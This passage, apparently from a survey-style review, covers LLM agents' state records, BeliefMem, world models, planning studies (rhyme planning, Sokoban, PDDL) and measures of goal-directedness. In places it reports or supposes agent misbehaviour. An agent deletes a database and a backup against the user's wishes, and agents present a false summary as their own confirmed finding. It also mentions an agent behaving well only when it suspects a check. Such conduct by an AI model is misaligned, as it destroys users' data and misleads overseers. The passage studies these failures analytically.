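In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how strongly the project's state affected the agent. Some agents had only the plan and the transcript, while others also received an accurate checklist at every turn. In a third version, software tracked the project and gave the agent guidance on the current request, such as a notice that the step was already done. In the fourth, the software also blocked actions that broke the rules. The table shows the percentage of ten-step projects completed without a single error, with 128 episodes per result.

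| What the agent received | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 38 | 80 | 25 |
| Accurate checklist | 55 | 80 | 32 |
| Instruction for the current request | 84 | 88 | 68 |
| Instruction and blocking | 98 | 95 | 98 |

Models running without reasoning benefited much less from the checklist than from an explicit instruction. In one episode, the user mentioned a finished step again and gave a new order number. Qwen3-235B replied that the checklist marked the step as done, then repeated the step. As in the experiment with locked files, the model was given the correct state but chose the wrong action.

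The agent succeeded 70% of the time with a list it wrote itself and 55% with the accurate checklist, even though nothing checked the agent's entries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down a state may influence a model more than reading it. The advantage of blocking over instructions is less certain for Qwen3-235B. The main scoring counts a step as repeated even if the agent only quotes its old code while declining to repeat it, and the difference is no longer statistically significant under more lenient scoring.

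Stronger control also makes errors in the record more harmful. When the researchers inserted an average of 0.8 errors per episode into the software's state, success with blocking fell from 98% to 72%, and with 1.9 errors it fell to 41%. The software also has to match each user request to the right step. After another model reworded the requests, the software matched nearly 98% of them correctly, but success fell from 92% to 58% with instructions and from 100% to 78% with blocking. One mistaken match in 44 turns can make an episode fail, especially if the agent skips a step that the software wrongly marked as finished.

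Blocking works best for rules that software can check reliably. On a test of airline customer service, it raised Qwen3-235B's success from 39% to 54%, but made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted actions that broke the rules. On another test, the agent had to recognize from ordinary text when to act. Showing Qwen3-235B the record gave 77% success on this test, compared with 70 to 72% for the stronger controls. For Qwen3.6-35B, blocking based on the software's judgement reduced success to 55%, from 63% with the transcript alone.

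### Storing uncertainty

Records can be wrong because they state a guess as a fact. Suppose the server agent gets no reply from a service and writes "the service is down" in its memory. If it then avoids the service, it will never see the successful reply that would correct the note. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a store called BeliefMem that instead keeps several explanations, such as "down" and "temporarily limiting requests", each with a confidence value between 0 and 1.

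New evidence of strength $\Delta$ for an explanation changes its confidence from $p$ to

$$p' = \min\big(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\big).$$

If the explanation "down" has a confidence of 0.7 and another timeout supports it with strength 0.5, its confidence rises to 0.85. Confidence is capped to leave room for doubt. If new evidence supports a competing explanation, the confidence of "down" falls to 0.25. When the agent searches its memory, it gets all the stored explanations with their confidence values.

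On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, an agent using BeliefMem succeeded 58.7% of the time with all its memories and 59.9% with half of them. The best competing memory system reached 54.0%, and an agent with no memory reached 22.4%. On questions about long conversations, BeliefMem scored 42.4 with GPT-4o-mini. Mem0, a widely used system that stores single conclusions, scored 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it. Its developers had reported 41.0, so BeliefMem's advantage may be small.

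The researchers also tested which parts of BeliefMem mattered. Hiding the confidence values from the agent lowered success on ALFWorld from 59.9% to 51.8%. Storing only one conclusion for each fact lowered it to 28.7%. Mem0 also stores single conclusions but reached 39.8%, so part of the drop to 28.7% probably has another cause.

Liao and colleagues describe BeliefMem's values as confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities. The values are not a belief state in the strict sense, because they need not add up to one and the model itself estimates the strength of the evidence. The formula also treats each piece of evidence as independent, so five timeouts caused by the same brief network fault would raise the confidence in "down" as much as five separate failures.

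### Is a record part of the agent?

Clark and Chalmers compare two people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers where it is. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto already believed the museum was there before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled the address. For a notebook to count as memory, its owner must have it reliably at hand, consult it easily and trust it automatically. Clark and Chalmers also consider a fourth condition, that the owner consciously accepted the information in the past.

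The case for counting an agent's records as memory is in one respect stronger than the case for Otto's notebook, because Otto's brain still retains other memories. After compaction, an agent's past can affect its next action only through its records and the environment. GPT-6.1 Terra started every run from the same history, but it kept to the plan in 14 of 20 runs with one kind of record and in none with the other. These records therefore fully meet the general definition of state.

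One objection is that a record does nothing until something reads and interprets it, so the record is only an input and the agent's real state is in the model's activations as it reads. For example, the same checklist led to 55% success with Qwen3-235B and 32% with Qwen3.6-35B. But activations normally last for only one call, so they can't explain how a decision at step 12 affects step 320. The objection would also exclude much of human memory, since Inga's knowledge of the address also does nothing until she recalls it.

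The objection does show that storing a record is not enough. The agent always has a summary that is included in every prompt, but a saved transcript matters only if the agent would open it in some situation. Woolford and Suzuki compared two versions of their method that had the same search tool. Only one gave the agent information about what compaction had removed and how to get it back. With that information, 8 of 37 searches were for earlier designs or decisions, compared with none of 37 without it, even though the answer was still in the log.

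An agent that automatically trusts its summary can also adopt a conclusion it never reached. Of the 35 summaries Pi produced with Qwen3.8-27B, 26 stated flatly that changing the copy function was impossible, although the agent had concluded the opposite. Some agents then treated this as their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no official way to do it. The agents had never accepted that conclusion before compaction, so under the fourth condition it would not count as their memory. It was still part of their state, because it was in the prompt and could affect what they did next.

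## Predicting the consequences of actions

The programming agent that deleted the old database at step 320 had lost the user's instruction to keep it. It might still have stopped if it had worked out what the deletion would do and compared that with leaving the database alone. An agent reasons about consequences in this sense if:

- it forms a prediction of what would follow from an action,
- the prediction differs between the actions it could take, and
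- its choice would change if the prediction changed.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes a policy, which gives the probability of each action, from a forward model, or world model, which predicts each action's consequences. An agent may have a good forward model without using it to choose actions, and the theorems about competent agents don't rule this out.

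Suppose an agent with orders to free disk space writes "this will delete the backup" and then deletes the backup. The agent may have considered the loss and cared more about the space, or the prediction may have had no effect on its choice. To find out, a researcher can stop the agent just before it runs the command and change the sentence to "this will delete the only copy of the customer records" or "this will delete an empty folder". If the agent deletes equally often over many runs of each version, the written prediction doesn't affect its choice. If it spares the customer records and deletes the folder, it does reason about consequences, and the problem is how little it values the backup. Clearer instructions about what to protect could help in that case, but not if the agent ignores its predictions.

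Editing the sentence tests only the written prediction. The network may form another prediction in its activations, which researchers can change only by intervening on the activations.

### Habits, copied plans and late explanations

An agent that makes a backup before every update may appear to be using foresight when it is only repeating a sequence that training rewarded. After learning that the backup disk was failing, an agent acting from habit would still save the backup there, while one that predicted the outcome would pick another disk.

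A model can also copy a plan from its training text. This is easy with published planning puzzles, so *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) replaces names such as "airplane_1" with random ones such as "air_4f77ec". The new names make recall less likely but don't rule it out, because the puzzle's structure stays the same. A stricter test would change one rule so that the familiar plan fails.

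When a model makes a choice before writing its reasoning, the after-the-fact explanation is harder to detect because it still appears before the choice in the text. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that probes could predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, the model often switched, and its reasoning often justified the new decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found a similar effect in question answering. After the researchers steered a model to a wrong answer, its reasoning often contained false statements and a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

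Some decisions come during the reasoning rather than before it. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) describes a detector trained to spot unnecessary tool calls by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.083 at the end of the prompt and 0.676 at the end of the reasoning, so the model seems to have reached this decision while it reasoned. Another kind of tool error was easy to detect at the end of the prompt. Even in the same model, a prediction in a reasoning trace may therefore contribute to some decisions and come after others have been made.

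### Simulating actions before taking one

Developers can make an agent use predictions by building the comparison into the harness:

1. **Propose.** The model suggests several possible actions.
2. **Predict.** A world model, which may be the same language model with a different prompt, describes what each action would lead to.
3. **Score.** A model or program rates each predicted outcome.
4. **Choose.** The harness carries out the action with the best score.
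5. **Observe.** The environment returns the real outcome.
6. **Correct.** The harness compares the real outcome with the prediction and updates the world model or its notes.

If an action can have several outcomes, its score is their average value, weighted by probability:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid h, a)\, V(o),$$

where $h$ is the history, $o$ is a possible outcome and $V(o)$ is its value, including whatever the agent can still achieve afterwards.

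Say a server's disk is full and tonight's job needs space. Deleting an old backup frees enough space with probability 0.95, and compressing the logs does so with probability 0.7. Completing the job is worth 10. There is a 5% chance that someone will need the backup later, and its loss would then cost 100. If the agent gets only one attempt, the scores are

$$\text{delete: } 0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5, \qquad \text{compress: } 0.7 \times 10 = 7.$$

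Deleting the backup is more likely to finish the job tonight, but it has the lower score. The gap widens if the agent has time for another attempt. If compression fails, the agent can still delete the backup, so compressing first is worth 7 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 8.35. If the agent deletes the backup first, it can't restore it and try compression instead.

The choice depends on how good the prediction is. If the agent estimates a 1% chance of needing the backup instead of 5%, deletion seems to be worth 8.5, and an agent that considers only one attempt will choose it. An agent that looks two steps ahead will still compress first, because that now seems to be worth 9.55.

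Many systems predict only the most likely outcome. In this example, that would hide the risk, because the most likely result of either action is that the job runs and nobody misses anything. Both actions would score 10 unless the scoring model itself accounted for possible later problems.

World models for language agents usually predict text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven kinds of environment, including websites, phones and software projects. When an agent is about to run a Python script that needs too much memory, the model has to work out the size of the arrays and predict the error message. The game-playing agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) describes the next state and the expected reward in ordinary sentences.

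*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) shows how the last step can work without changing the weights. The harness withholds the world model's low-confidence predictions. If a prediction leads the agent to revise its draft action, the world model predicts the outcome of the revised action too. After the action, the harness stores the actual outcome and uses any mismatch with the prediction to revise the text that the world model reads next time.

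### From search to training

The idea predates computers that could implement it. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and can try out actions on it. In 1948, Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked.

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) used one language model both to propose steps towards a solution and to predict the state that each step would produce. A search program used these predictions to explore a tree of possible continuations, spending more effort on branches that looked promising. The search took place entirely in text, without interacting with a real environment.

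Predicting consequences is useful for web agents because some clicks can't be undone. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable item. At the time, GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks on WebArena, a test with simulated websites, while people completed 78.24%. The paper's own agent simulated the result of each candidate action before choosing one. WebDreamer, the system in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), used a language model's existing knowledge of websites to predict and score the next pages.

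Since 2025, much of the work has moved from simulation during a task to training beforehand. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), agents try actions and then train to predict the states that followed, which requires no rewards. Meta's *CWM* (2025), a model with 32 billion weights, applies the idea to programs. Meta trained it on records of Python programs running and of agents working in software environments. *Debugging code world models* (2026) explains the format of the program records, in which each executed statement is an action and the values of all the variables are the state. For a function that adds 1 to its input, the record might give x = 3, then the addition, then y = 4. CWM can simulate a program line by line in this format, and Meta reports early signs that doing so helps the model reason about code.

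Two projects connect prediction more closely to the choice of action. The agent in *WMLLM* (2026) must predict the result of its proposed solution before it acts, and errors in the prediction lower its training reward. In *Internalizing the Future* (2026), the agent writes a short summary of what it expects to happen and then acts based on it.

### Does better prediction lead to better choices?

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the link directly on the household tasks of ALFWorld, using versions of Qwen3-4B for all the models. At every step, the agent proposed four actions. A world model predicted what the agent would observe after each one, and a critic model estimated the chance of eventual success from there. The researchers kept the agent and the critic fixed and changed only the source of the outcomes.

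| How the agent chose among its four proposals | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The most common proposal | 56.9% |
| Outcomes predicted without training on this environment | 61.7% |
| Outcomes predicted after training | 66.4% |
| True outcomes, from a copy of the environment | 70.4% |

Better predictions led to better choices here because the harness forced every choice to depend on them. In the second row, an ordinary language model predicted outcomes well enough to improve the agent's choices. This is some evidence against Yann LeCun's 2022 argument, as reported by van Duijn and colleagues, that models which generate text token by token lack world models in principle.

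The gains came despite weaknesses in both the world model and the critic. The trained world model was exactly right for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects. For example, it could predict that an open drawer would close, but often had to guess what was inside a closed one. Among 195 pairs of actions with different success rates, the critic ranked the better action higher only 57% of the time. It did much better when the difference was greatest, correctly ranking 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action had led to success in all three trial runs and the other in none.

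Gao and colleagues then used the comparisons as training data. One round of training raised the agent's success from 57.1% to 65.3% when it acted alone. The same amount of training to favour the most common proposal left it at 56.9%, so the benefit came from the information about outcomes. In the full method, the agent, critic and world model all keep learning from the agent's actions. This method reached 87.5% on ALFWorld, compared with 63.5% for the standard training method it builds on. On ScienceWorld, a harder set of simulated science tasks, it reached 52.9%, compared with 39.3%.

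After this training, the agent works without the world model or the critic. It more often completes necessary steps first, such as washing a plate before putting it away. But this may be a habit shaped by predictions made during training, in which case the agent need not predict anything when it acts.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, cast doubt on a different kind of training, in which the agent learns to predict the next observation but is not required to use its predictions. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an older small model. The first learned from the true next observations. The second learned from real observations that belonged to other steps, so its targets were wrong. The third received random rewards. The table shows the results on ALFWorld when the prompt listed the permitted actions.

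| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True outcomes | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Wrong outcomes | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The agent trained on wrong outcomes was about 30 points less accurate in its predictions than the one trained on true outcomes, but its success rate was less than three points lower. When the prompt did not list the permitted actions, the agent trained on true outcomes scored 9%, while the other two scored 14 to 15%. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something other than accurate prediction. All the trained versions considered more alternatives in their reasoning and got stuck repeating actions far less often.

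In one run, the agent trained on wrong outcomes had to heat an apple. It wrote that the microwave would not work and considered the stove, but used the microwave anyway and succeeded. Like the agent that correctly foresees the loss of the backup and still deletes it, this agent acted against its own prediction, but here the prediction was wrong.

Prediction may still be useful to agents despite these results. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Rubik's cubes by Prakhar Gupta and colleagues, in which models that represented the cube more accurately gained more from later training. But a higher success rate after training on predictions doesn't by itself show that the agent has become better at predicting the consequences of its actions.

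Agents that can choose whether to simulate often use simulation badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 a perfect simulator, a copy of the environment in which they could try any action without consequences. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a way through rooms and moving objects with a robot arm. With the simulator, average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task, and its success fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of tasks, and its success on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%. Requiring the agents to simulate before acting made the results even worse.

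The simulator was exact, so the agents must have used it badly. Many kept replanning without making progress. Others simulated only the action they already favoured, which could confirm their choice but not reveal a better one. The harness in Gao's experiment avoided both problems by simulating every proposal once and picking the best. Newer models may manage this without help, but Qian and colleagues did not test them. The team also left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost.

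### A rhyme chosen in advance

A model may also look ahead without writing anything down. In 2025, Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) explains that a model can improvise such a line, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or plan it, choosing the rhyme first and writing towards it. Anthropic's researchers expected the model to improvise.

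To find out, they broke the activations down into features, patterns that each respond to roughly one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. As TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports, the line ended in "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", and in "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme. The earlier words of the line also changed to lead up to the new ending. In 25 poems, the researchers inserted a planned word they had chosen, and the model ended the line with it 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

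The model thus represented a future word and wrote the line to fit it. This is a limited kind of planning, because the word is part of the model's own output. Claude can write "rabbit" at the end of its line, but a server agent doesn't control whether a restart works. The study also doesn't show that the model compared the two rhymes by their consequences.

Open models plan much less. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a word as planned only if its representation causes the model to write the word later (forward planning) and also shapes the words before it (backward planning). They gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Of the five sizes they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed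 it. Removing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in cases where a model had failed made it more likely. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line around it.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether models use the information that probes can read from them. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of runs, though the test used only five pairs of poems, so the true figure could plausibly be from 48% to 78%. The swap had almost no effect in any other model, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights, so size alone doesn't explain which models plan. When those models needed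 a rhyme, they went back to the last word of the first line, much as a model can look up an event in its transcript instead of keeping a running count.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

The most complete evidence of planning inside a network comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) examines a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards alone. Its designers gave it no separate world model, but it runs three rounds of computation before each move. The researchers counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences and let them influence its moves.

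The researchers trained simple probes to predict, for each square of the grid, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the picture of the board, so they weren't just solving the puzzle themselves. When drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets.

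The plans also changed as the network computed. In one puzzle, the network first planned a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers could steer the network to form and carry out a different plan by altering the activations that encoded its plan. Extra rounds of computation before a move improved the network's play.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism in a network of this kind. Some of the network's weights encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a transition model. The network uses these weights to extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that an alternative can form.

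These networks satisfy all three conditions, although the evidence that they evaluate their plans relies more on individual examples than the evidence that the plans affect their moves does. They are also small and trained on a single game. Nobody has traced a comparable process from proposal to evaluation to action inside a large language model.

### Where models stand on planning benchmarks

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) shows that frontier language models can now plan. A few years ago, language models failed at planning problems that ordinary software solves in seconds, and several influential studies concluded that they could not plan at all.

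Their problems are written in PDDL, a formal language for stating what each action requires and changes. For example, a truck can drive to London only if a road connects London with its current city, and afterwards the truck is in London. The researchers generated 360 new problems of eight types, some of which need more than 1,000 steps, and a program checked every plan. The models could not use tools. The last column shows the results after the researchers replaced every meaningful name with random characters, which makes no difference to planning software.

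| System | Problems solved | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planning software tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best planning software, and removing the names reduced its score only slightly. Its reasoning traces show that it still recognized four of the eight problem types, including Sokoban, from their structure. Memory may have helped with those. But it never identified the other four, and it solved only seven fewer problems across them without the names, so recall can't explain most of its success.

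Each action in a valid plan must be possible in the situation that the earlier actions have produced, so a model has to keep track of consequences somehow. A general method can reduce how much it has to track. In problems about stacking blocks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, so it didn't have to predict how partly built stacks would get in each other's way. In Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable, Gemini solved 15 of 45 problems and the best software solved 22. The software is also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan, and it uses far less computing power.

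Scores on PlanBench, an older and easier set of problems, are close to the maximum. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of 97% of problems across four PlanBench tasks without help. The smaller GPT-5-mini solved 76.6% on its own and 91.6% as part of a system that works through a PDDL version of each problem.

All these problems specify exactly what every action does. The agent with the full disk doesn't have that information, so it has to estimate how likely compression is to free enough space and whether anyone will need the backup. A model that plans perfectly from given rules can still get those estimates wrong.

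## What it means for an agent to have a goal

A prediction that deleting a backup will free disk space doesn't settle whether an agent should delete it. In the example of the full disk, the harness also supplied a number for the value of each outcome. Most language-model agents have no such numbers. They have an instruction in the prompt and a network that training has shaped, and people still say that the agent "has the goal" of freeing disk space. That phrase can refer to four different things:

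- **An instruction.** The prompt tells the agent to free disk space.
- **A pattern in behaviour.** The assumption that the agent is trying to free disk space predicts its actions better than other assumptions do.
- **A represented target.** The network's activations encode the outcome, such as 50 gigabytes free, and changing this encoding changes what the agent does.
- **A disposition left by training.** Training has made the agent tend towards some outcome across many prompts, such as finishing quickly or pleasing whoever grades its work, even if no prompt mentions it.

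An agent can have a goal in one of these senses without having it in the others. If the agent ignores the instruction, the goal exists only as text. If it deletes every file it comes across, it may look as if it is trying to free space without representing how much space is free. A disposition can also differ from what the developers intended. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network often steered its character past it to the end. During training, nobody could have told from its behaviour whether it was heading for the coin or the end of the level.

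### A thermostat, a chess program and a failed repair

A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a target in a minimal sense, although it has no prompt and no training. It compares the temperature with the setting, and turning the dial changes when the heating comes on. We can predict its behaviour by saying it wants the room at 20 degrees, but the rule "heating on when the sensor reads below 20" works just as well. If someone puts a hot lamp next to the thermostat, the rule works better, because the heating stays off while the room gets cold.

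A traditional chess program also has a target that anyone can find in its code, which contains a test for checkmate and a formula for scoring positions. Few people could trace the program's calculations by hand, but any player who assumes it is trying to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen. A network trained to choose winning moves without searching ahead may play similarly, although its code doesn't specify the target. Its goal is a disposition to choose such moves, and experiments are needed to determine whether its activations also represent winning.

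Suppose a programming agent has to fix a bug. It reads the error message, edits a function, runs the test, reads the new error and tries a different edit. After 50 steps it runs out of time, and the test still fails. Each edit responded to the latest error, which is hard to explain unless the agent was trying to fix the bug. An agent that made one random edit and stopped would have the same result, but a measure of goal-directedness should distinguish the two.

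### Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of nature and the thing's physical make-up. The design stance assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent:

1. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it can perceive.
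2. Work out what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose.
3. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

Dennett held that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behavior reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs and goals, and no further inner fact is needed. The thermostat barely qualifies, because the intentional stance adds almost nothing to the design stance. The chess program qualifies much more clearly. So does the programming agent, because the intentional stance lets us explain its failures by a false belief, such as a wrong idea of where the bug is.

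MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. They start with a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a score. For every average score that an agent could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it while otherwise choosing as randomly as possible. Together, these policies describe agents that pursue $U$ with every level of competence. The measure then asks how much better the best-fitting of these policies, $\pi'$, predicts the real agent's actions than a uniform guess does:

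$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_t \left( \log \pi'(a_t \mid x_t) - \log \frac{1}{n_t} \right) \right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy, $x_t$ is what it sees at step $t$, $a_t$ is its action and $n_t$ is the number of actions available. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and can see which side has the cheese. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit. One that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time but scores zero, because the goal doesn't help to predict its choices.

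A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the measure covers agents that do worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that one might prefer a negative score here, but argue that the measure captures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident.

The measure still mixes motivation with skill. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may be keen on cheese but have poor eyesight, and a mouse with good eyesight that doesn't always try could get the same score.

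### Correcting for ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They compare what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

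The $R$ terms are the average results of the agent, of random actions, and of the best policy with the agent's level of ability. For example, if random actions produce a tower 15 cm high and the agent is able to build one of 17 cm but builds one of 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. An agent with little ability can still score 1 if it does as well as it can.

The difficult part is estimating what the agent could have done. In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the tallest possible tower. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm high. The model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by a tenth of the block's height. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, each time adding recorded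 errors to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of the simulated towers is an estimate of how tall a tower the model would build if it measured as carefully as it does when measuring is its only task.

In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes it only had to name the arrangement, and other times it had to build the towers while the software replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

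Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and prompt length did not explain the decline. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then started building without doing so.

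Goal-directedness also differed from success. No model built the two equal towers perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but it did no better than the others when it also had to choose the arrangement, so its goal-directedness score was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a general property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" only partly improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

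The correction works only if the model can combine the parts of a task. Otherwise a failure of planning looks like a lack of effort, and in three of the four tasks the researchers had to hint to the model that its first arrangement might not be the best. The correction also assumes that models try harder on short, separate tasks than on long ones. If a model measures carelessly even when measuring is its only task, the estimate of its ability will be too low and its score too high.

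A low score can also be due to a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal effectively, but the score covers only the goal in the prompt. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so these results can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

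### One behaviour, several goals

Suppose that for a year the warehouse agent reorders every item in time. It may be trying to keep the shelves full, to follow the manager's instructions or to pass the weekly stock check. As long as all three goals lead to the same orders, they predict its behaviour equally well. Any consistent behaviour fits some utility function perfectly. The mouse that always turns left scores zero for cheese but a full bit for a utility function that rewards turning left. A high score therefore means little if the researcher chose the goal to fit the behaviour.

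Experimenters can tell possible goals apart by changing the environment, for example by cancelling the stock checks. An observer who can design new environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, provided that the agent sees everything, always chooses the best action and generalizes perfectly (Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, 2016, cited in Arghal, Chen and colleagues, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026). Language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. An agent that wants to pass checks may also behave well whenever it suspects it is being checked.

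False beliefs also make an agent's goal harder to identify. An agent that orders 50 boxes for a full shelf may want a surplus or may think the shelf is empty. According to Arghal and colleagues, Alexis Bellot and others proved in 2025 that differences between an agent's world model and the real environment strictly limit what observers can infer about its goals from its behaviour. This is a reason to look inside the network, where an experiment might detect the belief separately from the action.

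### Looking for a goal inside a maze-solving agent

Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The agent receives a complete map of a square grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal. Its instructions are to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it makes one move at a time. The researchers generated 300 grids, 7 to 15 squares wide and ranging from completely open to maze-like, and ran the agent ten times on each.

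The agent made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. So a fixed habit, such as a preference for moving right, can't explain its success.

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. But it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another test, one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, and the agent picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

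Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. Removing those sentences when there is no door would help distinguish a disposition learned in training from a misapplied instruction.

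#### The map in the activations

To find out what the agent represents, the researchers trained probes on its activations just before and just after it reasoned about a move. Given the activations and the coordinates of one square, a probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A non-linear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, was right for about 70% of squares, and up to 75.7% on grids 11 squares wide. A linear probe was right for only 39.1% on those grids, so if the model has a map, a linear probe can't recover most of it.

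In the decoded maps, the probe usually labelled the positions of the agent and the goal correctly, but it also gave those labels to several neighbouring squares. Its best guess for either position was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. It often missed walls.

The researchers then calculated the best moves on each decoded map, using the probe's top prediction for each of the two positions. The table compares these moves with the agent's actual moves.

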